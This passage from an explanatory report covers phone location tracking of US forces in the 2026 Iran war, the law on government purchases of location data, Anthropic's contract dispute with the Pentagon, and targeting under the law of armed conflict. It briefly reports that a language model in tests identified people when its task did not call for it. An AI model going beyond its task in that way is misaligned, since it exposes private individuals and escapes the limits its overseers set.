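Miller said that at least some of the queries could be linked to an Iranian mobile operator, and that their technical fingerprint matched several others. Iranian operators have roaming agreements across the Gulf, so they can send such queries without leasing an address. If Iran sent the queries, it used its own access to the signalling network and bought nothing, so they are probably not what CENTCOM meant by commercial location data.

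Iran is the most likely sender, although senders can forge an operator's identity on this network, as Miller's earlier work showed. The queries came just before and during a war in which Iran was trying to hit American forces, and officials in the Gulf suspected Iran or its allies. Wyden has also cited a Department of Homeland Security presentation that listed Iran among the "primary countries" using SS7 to target American subscribers.

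The records show only failed attempts, because firewalls blocked the queries. Like the logs behind *Bad Connection*, they do not cover networks without firewalls. Miller told the Financial Times that Iran "absolutely has capabilities" to get phone locations in real time, but that is a judgement about what Iran can do rather than evidence that it did so.

It is also hard to tell how large the campaign was, because the Financial Times gives no number of queries or phones. A Bahraini government spokesperson replied that there are "always attempts to breach network security globally". That is true, and without figures for an ordinary month, outsiders cannot tell how unusual the wave was. But the timing and the matching fingerprints are difficult to explain as everyday traffic.

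Miller said the senders were "targeting specific devices", which means they already had phone or SIM numbers. Such a number shows that a phone belongs to an American network, but not whether its owner is a soldier, an oil engineer or a tourist. If the senders knew they were looking for military personnel, they must have had another source, such as a stolen list or a broker's file that linked names to numbers. Nobody has publicly identified such a source.

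Nikita Shah, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the campaign "a step up in sophistication" for Iran, according to NDTV. But customers of First Wap were already locating phones this way by 2012. Even a successful query would usually have identified only the network cell the phone was in, and a cell in a city like Manama could contain many hotels.

### Advertising data in Iraqi Kurdistan

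The most specific claim about advertising data comes from a US official who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times. The official thought that Iranian-linked groups had followed phones in Iraqi Kurdistan using commercially sold advertising databases. The newspaper also quotes a person familiar with the matter, possibly the same official, as saying that Iran was suspected of using advertising software there to find hotels that housed US government staff and contractors.

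A database may be days out of date, while ad-buying software can show a phone's location almost live. Rayzone reportedly used such software by posing as an advertiser. Neither account names a product or a seller.

Finding a hotel this way would be fairly simple. American forces are present at Erbil's airport, so a buyer could list phones seen there and look for hotels where several of them now spend the night. But the airport also serves civilians. Airline crews and business travellers go from there to hotels too, and location errors could place some of them on the military side. The buyer would do better with phones that had stayed at the base for weeks or had earlier appeared at a base in the United States.

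The official's belief fits the threat reports that CENTCOM described three months earlier, but the two may rest on the same intelligence.

### The strikes on hotels

Iran and allied militias attacked several hotels during the war, which is the main reason people suspect that tracking led to strikes. The best-documented attack hit the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain, on the morning of 1 March. It injured two US Defense Department employees and at least two civilians, according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm. Airwars's sources describe a drone, while the Financial Times describes a missile.

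Iran could have identified this hotel as a target years earlier from information available online, without phone data. Defense One's *‘It sounded relentless’* (2026) calls it one of a handful of hotels popular with visiting US officials, and a frequent choice for military and embassy events. The Financial Times found in a public spending database that the hotel had held several contracts to provide the Defense Department with lodging, laundry and other services.

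Phone data could still have helped to confirm that Americans were staying at the Crowne Plaza that weekend. However, NTD's *US Troops at Risk of Being Targeted Using Phone Location Data* (2026) reports that a CENTCOM spokesperson said on 28 May that there was no reason to believe smartphone location data had informed a drone strike in early March that injured two US military personnel in a Bahrain hotel. That was almost certainly the Crowne Plaza strike.

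The attacks in Iraq are harder to assess:

- On 3 and 4 March, Saraya Awliyah al Dam, a front group for Iran-backed militias, claimed drone attacks on hotels in Erbil. It said that US service members were staying in the one it attacked on 4 March, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Iranian-backed militias continue attacks on US forces in Iraq* (2026).
- A drone attack on the Arjaan Rotana, an upscale hotel in central Erbil, caused no casualties, and the governor said it had been "foiled". The New Region reported that the US embassy had warned shortly before of attacks on hotels "frequented by foreigners".
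- On 16 March a drone hit a hotel in Baghdad without causing casualties. Security sources identified it as the Al-Rasheed, which stands in the same fortified district as the US embassy, according to Al-Monitor's *Drone attack hits hotel in Baghdad, no injuries reported* (2026).

Erbil is the only place with both a claim about advertising data and a series of hotel attacks. Nobody has publicly linked a location record to an attack on a hotel there. The militias are Iraqi and could also have relied on city residents to watch hotel entrances.

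Iran had other ways to find Americans. Experts told the Financial Times that these included human spotters, and hotel reviews and Facebook posts that some personnel wrote while deployed. Russia was also giving Iran targeting information, according to an earlier Washington Post report cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). Asked whether adversaries were sharing intelligence with Tehran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that some were providing information "that they shouldn't".

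By late March it was publicly known that US troops were staying in hotels. Ben Ari's *Iran threatens Gulf hotels it says are housing US troops* summarises a New York Times report that many of the nearly 40,000 American troops in the region when the war began had moved to hotels and offices after Iran damaged their bases. Iran's Revolutionary Guard asked civilians in Gulf countries to report where the troops had gone. The Iranian news agency Fars, citing unnamed sources, threatened hotels in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and named two in Damascus.

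The Guard's appeal suggests that phone tracking had not given Iran complete information. The Guard might also have wanted to check its tracking against reports that did not depend on soldiers' phones, such as a neighbour's sighting of soldiers in a lobby.

A US official told the Financial Times that "any claim suggesting data tracking played a significant role in attacks" was "a departure from the facts". The official was anonymous and offered no evidence, and the Pentagon had an obvious interest in denying the claim. Still, the denial is consistent with all other public information. CENTCOM's statement was about reports of tracking, and an adversary can track troops without hitting them. The denial also does not rule out a minor role, because it disputes only a "significant" one.

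An attack on a building that American forces had just moved into, and that had no public connection to them, would be better evidence of phone-based targeting, but a tip from a hotel employee could also explain it. Investigators would probably need Iranian targeting files or a data broker's sales records to settle the matter.

### MizarVision

Iran could also have read Chinese analyses of American deployments, some posted on social media. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to search open and commercial data for American forces. Before the war it catalogued the number and type of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and it tracked the aircraft carriers Gerald R. Ford and Abraham Lincoln as they sailed towards the region. The company is not part of China's military but holds a certificate that the military's suppliers need.

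The Philadelphia Inquirer lists MizarVision's inputs as satellite images and the position signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. Phone data is not among its known inputs, though MizarVision does not disclose its sources and could have others. Nothing it is known to have published required phone data, since satellite images can show, for example, aircraft on a runway.

The source of MizarVision's images is disputed. Some appear to come from Western companies, including Vantor and Airbus. Vantor said it sells no satellite images to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, which Chinese state media had named as a source, said it had checked and found that MizarVision's wartime images were not from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believes MizarVision buys many of its images from Jilin, a Chinese satellite constellation. A person in China's private defence industry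 said MizarVision had no real-time access to American satellites.

The company's claims may be exaggerated. It says it tracked the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance", but analysts doubt its claims because the operation took Beijing by surprise. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou company, published what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. US officials doubted that Chinese companies could intercept such communications.

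MizarVision does not name its customers, and it is not known whether Iran was one. But anyone could read the viral posts, and a count of the aircraft at each base would help a planner decide which base to attack. Satellite images are much less useful for finding soldiers in a hotel, because from above they look like any other guests. Phone data could help find them, but there is no public evidence that MizarVision or Iran combined it with satellite images.

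### Warnings and audits before the war

The Pentagon had known about the danger since 2016, when a contractor showed special operations commanders that commercial records could expose their troops in Syria. In 2021, officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had policies to protect personnel while allowing location features in some "low-risk situations". A 2023 oversight report found that the Pentagon "does not have a comprehensive mobile device and mobile application policy", according to Nextgov's *Several Pentagon commands failed to keep good track of classified mobile devices* (2024).

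In May 2025 the Army Cyber Institute at West Point produced a report on commercial tracking on the Army's networks, with six recommendations. A year later, the members of Congress who wrote to the Pentagon asked whether it had carried them out.

The Financial Times also reports that a "2024 review" launched by the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the military had not closed the advertising loophole in the phones it issues. The newspaper does not name the review, and neither of the two likely candidates fits well. One, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024), covered phones and other devices for secret information.

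The other followed a request in December 2024 from Wyden and Schmitt (2024), a Democratic and a Republican senator. They asked the Inspector General to investigate the security of the military's unclassified telephone communications after Chinese hackers had broken into several telecoms companies. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) replied that it would examine encryption, SS7 and the military's main contract for mobile service, and planned to finish by the end of September 2025. Its reply did not mention advertising IDs. The audit did not start until April 2025, according to the office's *Audit of the Security Over the DoD’s Unclassified Wireless Telecommunications* (2025).

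CENTCOM's own answers are better evidence about the phones, whichever review the newspaper meant. In April 2026 it wrote that personalised advertising was switched off on its government phones, but that a separate "Ad Targeting Information" setting was still active and users could change it. The members of Congress took this to mean that the advertising ID was still on. CENTCOM also did not expect to be able to disable location services completely on these phones until 6 May, about a month after the 38 days of heavy fighting ended.

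### Switching off the advertising ID

Over the summer, the services confirmed in letters that they had disabled the ID on the phones they issue. Wyden and Harrigan attached those letters to the one they sent to the Inspector General on 4 September, published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). The Army told Reuters when it had disabled the ID, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *US military turns off location trackers on devices*.

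| Service | When it disabled the advertising ID on its phones |
|---|---|
| Army | By February 2026 |
| Air Force | Android phones between 23 and 27 July 2026; no date for iPhones |
| Navy and Marine Corps | No date; confirmed on 22 July 2026 |
| Special Operations Command | No date; confirmed on 28 July 2026 |

The Army's date is hard to reconcile with CENTCOM's answer in April that its phones still had a targeting setting switched on. The discrepancy may exist because different offices manage the phones. CENTCOM was moving its phones to a new management server at the time, so a soldier's protection may have depended on who had issued the phone.

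Zach Edwards, co-founder of the advertising privacy company Decryptads, told Reuters that the change should keep the phones out of bulk data sales. He warned that apps might still track personnel in more complicated ways, such as by combining the device's technical details with network data. The change also does not prevent SS7 queries.

### Personal phones

The larger gap is soldiers' own phones, which CENTCOM does not ban. In its guidance, CENTCOM advises personnel to turn off location features when they don't need them and to review their privacy settings, but it also warns that turning location off does not always disable it fully. A secure phone offers little protection to someone who also carries an ordinary one. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official who now works for a company that sells secure communications, told the Financial Times that government employees often prefer their own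 smartphones to secure ones, or carry both.

Protection also has to cover nearly everyone in a group, so advice that most people follow may not be enough. Suppose 30 Americans are staying in a hotel and each of their phones has a 9 percent chance of appearing in a broker's file, the figure from the Boston data. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.91³⁰, or about 94 percent. If 25 of them leave their phones behind, it is still about 38 percent. Coverage in the Gulf may be quite different from Boston's, and one phone reveals the group's location only if the buyer has reason to think its owner is American military.

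In May the members of Congress asked the Pentagon to require personnel to disable the advertising ID on any personal phone they take on deployment or into a military facility. They also wanted the Pentagon to replace Google's Chrome browser with browsers that block trackers. Harrigan has separately proposed a law against selling data about government employees.

In late July, sources told Reuters that some US troops in Jordan had been told their phones would be confiscated within days, as Aaj News' *US military may require some troops in Mideast to surrender cell phones* (2026) reports. Another source said only that the military was considering confiscating phones in the region. Iran had resumed attacking American bases by then, and on 17 July it killed two US soldiers in Jordan, according to PBS's *U.S. military identifies 2 soldiers killed in Iranian attack on Jordan* (2026).

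The reported reason was concern about videos from troops' phones, and had little to do with advertising data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had warned in a letter of 28 July that these videos were helping Iran judge whether its strikes had worked. During one attack, a service member used camera glasses to record the way to a bunker, and the video was later posted by that service member. Cooper wrote that without such posts, Iran's forces would not know whether they had "missed by 50 meters" or hit a crowded building.

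Taking phones away would stop the videos and new location records, but records that brokers had already sold could still show where a unit's members live. Losing their phones would also cut soldiers off from their families, some of whom were already anxious about reports of strikes. It has not been reported whether the confiscations in Jordan went ahead.

### The request to the Inspector General

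In their September letter, Wyden and Harrigan wrote that location data from military sites was still on sale, and suggested three reasons. Some government phones might still have the advertising ID switched on, or might have had it switched off only recently. Brokers might be recognising phones without the ID. Or the data might come entirely from personal phones.

To find out, they proposed that the Inspector General take location data that the Pentagon and other agencies had already bought and search it for American bases, much as an enemy would. If records from a base still carried working advertising IDs after the service had disabled them on its own phones, those records would probably come from personal phones or from government phones that the change had missed. Comparing the IDs with the military's lists of devices could separate the two.

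The lawmakers asked for an answer by 2 October 2026, and the Inspector General does not appear to have published one. On 16 October, Raw Story's *Hegseth leaves troops exposed to spies as Pentagon ignores phone security warnings* (2026) reported that a new audit by the Inspector General had found that the Pentagon failed to fix security gaps in $2.67 billion of mobile phone contracts. This is probably the audit that followed the senators' request of December 2024, and if so, it came about a year later than planned. It covers the military's wireless carriers, so it is unlikely to show whose phones still appear in the brokers' files.

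## Rules on governments that buy data and analyse it with AI

American law protects people in the United States fairly well when the government forces a company to hand over their phone location records, but much less when the government buys similar records. Foreigners abroad have almost no protection in either case. Agencies write most of the remaining rules themselves. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a further limit in its terms for the Pentagon, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

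### From *Carpenter* to *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. The police usually need a warrant to conduct a search, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Whether something counts as a search depends largely on whether it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. For decades, courts ruled that people had no such expectation for records kept by a bank or a phone company, because they had shared the information with someone else.

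*Carpenter* departed from that rule in 2018, but the case concerned seven days of location history, so police could still argue that obtaining data for a shorter period revealed too little to count as a search.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Police identified Okello Chatrie with a geofence warrant, which required Google to find phones that had been near the building around the time of the robbery. An analyst can run much the same search with Webloc.

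The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case involved only a few hours of records. The justices held, six to three, that getting those records was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people keep their expectation of privacy even if they have opted in to Google's location history. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no such expectation. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, so *Chatrie* does not prohibit geofence warrants.

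### Is a purchase a search?

Both cases concerned orders that a company had to obey. The government says a purchase is different because nobody is forced to sell. A warrant lets the police override a refusal, but a broker that offers its data for sale has not refused. The Fourth Amendment also restricts the government, not private companies, which are generally free to volunteer what they know. It would also be odd if an Iranian front company could buy data that the Pentagon could not.

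Opponents reply that records of a month of someone's movements reveal the same things whether the government buys them or demands them. The phone company in *Carpenter* owned its records too, but the Court still held that the customer had a right to privacy in them. If a company can't waive that right by complying with a court order that falls short of a warrant, it is hard to see why it could waive it by selling the records.

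*Chatrie* weakens the government's argument that users consented when they let an app log their location. Chatrie had opted in, but the Court still found that a search had taken place. Kagan wrote that people do not share private information in this sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The ruling leaves intact the argument about willing sellers, because Google was acting under a warrant. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a government purchase of location data. For now, police need a warrant to get a few hours of location history from Google, while an agency with a Webloc licence may be able to search three years of it without one.

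One criminal investigation suggests that courts may be uncomfortable with the warrantless use of purchased location data. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had used Webloc to look for devices near a defence contractor's offices at the time of an arson. *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, reports that both the prosecutor and the judge expressed serious discomfort with the lack of a warrant, and that the ATF went back for a court order covering cell tower records. Wyden is a leading opponent of such purchases, and the judge's discomfort is not a legal ruling.

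On 18 June 2026 the ATF told Wyden and Michael Cloud, a Republican congressman from Texas, that it was cancelling its Webloc contract, and promised to check its other contracts for advertising data. The agency had used Webloc for 341 searches, of which 222 were tied to active case numbers, 64 were related to violent crime and 55 were for training and demonstrations. The decision, which binds no other agency, followed questions at a congressional hearing and a meeting with the lawmakers' staff.

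### Bills to stop the purchases

Congress could settle the question by passing a law. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would prohibit federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Wyden sponsors in the Senate, would ban purchases of Americans' sensitive data. It was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to Just Security.

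A ban limited to Americans' data would be hard to apply to a worldwide dataset, because location records don't state the phone owner's nationality. An agency could ask the seller to remove the records of every phone that had been in the United States, but this would miss Americans who live abroad. It would also remove the records of foreign visitors, some of whom an intelligence service might have good reason to track.

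### Why the likeliest targets have little protection

Almost none of these rules protect the people an American strike is most likely to hit. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico without a warrant. By the same reasoning, an Iranian officer in Tehran has no Fourth Amendment claim, whether the United States bought his phone's location data, intercepted it or hacked the phone to get it.

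For military targeting, the constitutional argument therefore mostly concerns American bystanders. A file covering Iraq or the Gulf will include data from the phones of American soldiers, contractors, journalists and aid workers. Their rights might limit how an agency stores and searches the file, but would not stop it from looking up everyone else.

### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, is the main set of rules for American intelligence agencies. The Defense Department applies it through procedures that the attorney general approves. The order and procedures authorise the department to collect information about foreign governments, organisations and people for many intelligence purposes. Most of their restrictions concern "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and some American organisations.

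The procedures allow intelligence staff to collect publicly available information about US persons, which they define to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A broker's file can therefore fall into the same category as a newspaper. Under the procedures, staff should also prefer public sources where feasible, because these are supposed to be the least intrusive. This preference makes sense for newspapers, but if a broker's file counts as public, it gives staff a reason to choose a record of someone's movements over a more limited inquiry that the rules class as intrusive.

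A 2022 report by the intelligence agencies' leadership found that commercial data was "generally less strictly regulated" although it could reveal "sensitive and intimate information" about people (quoted in Bang and Gallagher, *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*).

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded in 2024 with a policy framework for commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for data that is "sensitive", but it does not put location data on a list of sensitive types. As Just Security explains, each agency has to decide whether a dataset contains either of the following:

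- a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information
- more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of information on Americans' activities that establishes a pattern of life over an extended period

Suppose an agency buys a month of records from two million phones in Iraq, 3,000 of them owned by Americans. The framework does not settle whether 3,000 is a substantial number or whether a month is an extended period, so agencies could differ on whether to treat the file as sensitive.

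Agencies also choose which protections to apply. They can restrict access, require written justification and approval for a search, or delete information about Americans, but the framework does not require any of these for every sensitive file. The Defense Intelligence Agency's requirement of senior approval for each search of American devices predates the framework, and another agency could reasonably read the framework as requiring less.

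Some discretion may be justified, because commercially available information also includes ship registers and company accounts, and one rule would not suit every kind. But location data is clearly sensitive. The Supreme Court had singled it out as unusually revealing six years before the framework appeared.

Just Security warns that language models may make some of the framework's protections less effective, a possibility the framework does not address. A rule that requires approval before an analyst searches for a named American works only if the analyst supplies the name. But in the tests described earlier, a model sometimes identified people when the task did not call for it.

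### A European comparison

In the EU, the rules for intelligence services differ from country to country because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states.

Britain has one of the clearer rules. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep and examine a "bulk personal dataset", meaning a file mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The rule covers files the agencies have bought and applies regardless of the nationality of the people in them.

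A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. An intelligence service would struggle to argue that a record of somebody's movements over months qualifies. The warrant requirement applies to the three intelligence services but not to the armed forces, which is the larger gap for military targeting.

### Memorandum 11

The United States also had rules on using AI to analyse such data. President Joe Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI called for safeguards such as testing to find and reduce privacy risks. The Brennan Center notes that agencies could waive safeguards that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Almost all the oversight was internal.

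President Donald Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, prohibits using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not mention purchased data. Because the government considers the purchases lawful, the prohibition gives it no reason to stop analysing the data it buys. No one can enforce the memorandum in court.

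In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That fairly describes the surveillance paragraph by itself, which adds little to existing law. But the memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems and verify that they work, and it ordered a more detailed policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy was to be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies.

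The policy was due within 90 days, on 3 September 2026. No such policy appears to have been published by early December, so outsiders cannot tell what has replaced Biden's safeguards. One may still exist, because the memorandum does not require publication and also ordered a classified annex by the same date.

Memorandum 11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over much the same issue.

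### Anthropic's restriction and "any lawful use"

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let American intelligence and defence agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all such restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services.

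The surveillance dispute centred on bought data. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on electronic eavesdropping for intelligence. The company refused to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. The Brennan Center likewise says the restriction was aimed particularly at location records, financial information and other large datasets that the military had bought.

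The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to WFMD radio. His statement did not resolve the dispute, because the two sides defined surveillance differently. Just Security argues that the Pentagon's assurances do not cover data it buys. If so, using a broker's file to analyse the movements of millions of Americans would be a lawful use.

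Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such analysis might be legal, but argued that this was only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI, which could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life. The company also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon argued that suppliers should not decide how it uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves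 control over lawful military uses.

That objection is serious when a commander has minutes to act. It is weaker for bulk analysis of purchased records on Americans, which is seldom that urgent. The broader argument that Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance applies in both cases. But neither Congress nor the courts have yet limited such purchases, so Anthropic was proposing a restriction that did not exist in law, and the Pentagon opposed adding it.

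The restriction would have been hard to enforce. The California court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the prompts that officials sent to Claude and had no technical way to block a prohibited use. It would have had to rely on the Pentagon to comply or on someone to report a breach.

### Two courts, two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and it refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger sensitive government systems. The Pentagon formalised the designation in early March under two laws. Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department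 of War*.

Anthropic won in California and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the fullest account of the second ruling.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on manipulation by "any person" |
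| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the designation | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The California judge found no sign that Anthropic was a saboteur. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "we are very close here" on contract wording. The D.C. Circuit held that under the 2018 law a company can pose a risk by shaping its product not to do something the government wants, even if the company's motives are good.

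The courts also drew different conclusions from how Claude works. The California court found the case for the designation weaker because the government no longer claimed that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already running on government systems. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic could build its restrictions into a future model, since the company trains each new model and the Pentagon will need new ones.

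Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by then. The ruling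 does not settle whether analysing bought data about Americans counts as mass surveillance.

### What the other companies agreed to

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security reports that OpenAI says its agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance. In March, OpenAI had published amended wording that ruled out deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information.

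That wording comes close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it covers only intentional surveillance. An analyst searching a foreign city for militants could collect records about Americans without intending to. Also in March, Wyden asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI whether their contracts prohibited government customers from analysing commercial data such as location records. The answer matters more for companies that have not published such wording.

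All these contractual limits concern Americans. Even under the terms the Pentagon rejected, officials could apparently have used Claude to search a broker's file for the phones of Iranian officers, because those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented a strike based on that search if a human had decided to attack.

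## What the law of armed conflict requires of targeting with bought data

The law of armed conflict protects the people who live near an Iranian officer because it governs the attack itself. It applies in the same way whether the attacker bought the location data, intercepted it or got it from an informant. Contract terms and privacy laws that protect Americans do not protect these people.

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three still have to follow customary law, meaning practices that states observe because they consider them legally binding.

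| Article | What it requires | Binding as custom? |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 51, 52 | Attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. | Yes |
| 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. | Disputed |
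| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target. Choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. Call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. | Yes |
| 58 | As far as feasible, keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and move civilians away from them. | Largely accepted |
| 36 | Before adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare, determine whether international law would prohibit its use. | Disputed |

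Location data often leaves some doubt about whether a target is civilian, so the dispute over how to treat doubt matters a great deal. The Pentagon long held in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain, which has ratified the Protocol, says the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. None of these texts defines the required level of doubt as a percentage.

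No rule in the law of armed conflict forbids an army to buy location data. The 1907 Hague Regulations permit measures to obtain information about the enemy, and the Protocol's targeting rules concern attacks, which it defines as acts of violence. Human Rights Watch argues that governments must respect people's privacy wherever they live, but the United States and Israel have long denied that the main human rights treaty on privacy binds them outside their own territory. Even if Human Rights Watch is right, that duty would restrict some purchases without banning them all. The legal duties therefore fall mainly on whoever decides to attack.

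### A commander's phone and a house

In a hypothetical case, an army bought a file of location records three days ago. In the file, a phone that analysts link to an enemy commander appears at the same house every night for three weeks. The army wants to bomb the house tonight.

The records show that a device reported those coordinates at those times, and the latest is at least three days old. The attack depends on four further assumptions, which might have the following probabilities:

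- The phone is the commander's: 90 percent.
- He is still carrying it himself: 90 percent.
- The coordinates belong to this house and not a neighbour's: 80 percent.
- He will be there tonight: 70 percent.

If each figure assumes that the earlier assumptions are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 percent. At least one is therefore more likely than not to be false, even though each looks fairly strong.

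Human Rights Watch concludes that phone location data cannot establish that a specific person is in a place at a specific time. It also says that GPS alone is not accurate enough for a precision attack on a phone. The second claim is overstated for an attack on a detached house, since a good GPS position is accurate to a few metres. The first is stronger, because better GPS would not reveal who is carrying the phone.

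The commander is a lawful target even at home, as Human Rights Watch accepts. His family and neighbours are still civilians, and the army has to weigh the expected harm to them. This is harder because the data shows him at the house at night, when his family is most likely to be there too. Article 57 also requires the army to consider less harmful options, such as using a smaller weapon or attacking his car on an empty road.

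The army must do everything feasible to verify the target, which states generally take to mean everything practically possible in the circumstances. There is no fixed list of checks, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, and a commander who relies on intelligence services still has to assess how reliable their information is. For this house, the army could try several:

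- Newer records from the broker could show whether the phone still comes to the house, but not who brings it.
- A signalling query could show within seconds whether the phone is in that part of the city tonight.
- An intercepted call could confirm the commander's voice.
- A drone that watches for an evening could show who arrives and whether children live there.
- Current maps and satellite images could reveal a school or clinic next door.

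The man's three-week routine is a reason to wait, since if he comes home every night, he will probably come home tomorrow. If he is about to order an assault and no drone is free, fewer checks are feasible, and the army may be excused for skipping those it cannot make. But its old records are still no better as evidence. If substantial doubt remains, the attack is unlawful even under the British reading of the Protocol.

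Suppose an AI system ranked this house first among 10,000 candidates. The legal test is the same, and the commander needs to know what the rank means. It may reflect how important the man is rather than how likely he is to be there. A rank based on the same phone records adds no evidence. Taking the top entry from a long list also tends to select errors, because a mistake that inflates a house's score helps put it first.

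The system might instead have found an independent intercept that places the commander in the house. That would strengthen the case if the person who decides can see the intercept and judge it. Human Rights Watch argues that acting on such recommendations without enough scrutiny, and harming civilians as a result, violates the laws of war. A 20-second check like the one an Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets would leave most questions about this house unanswered.

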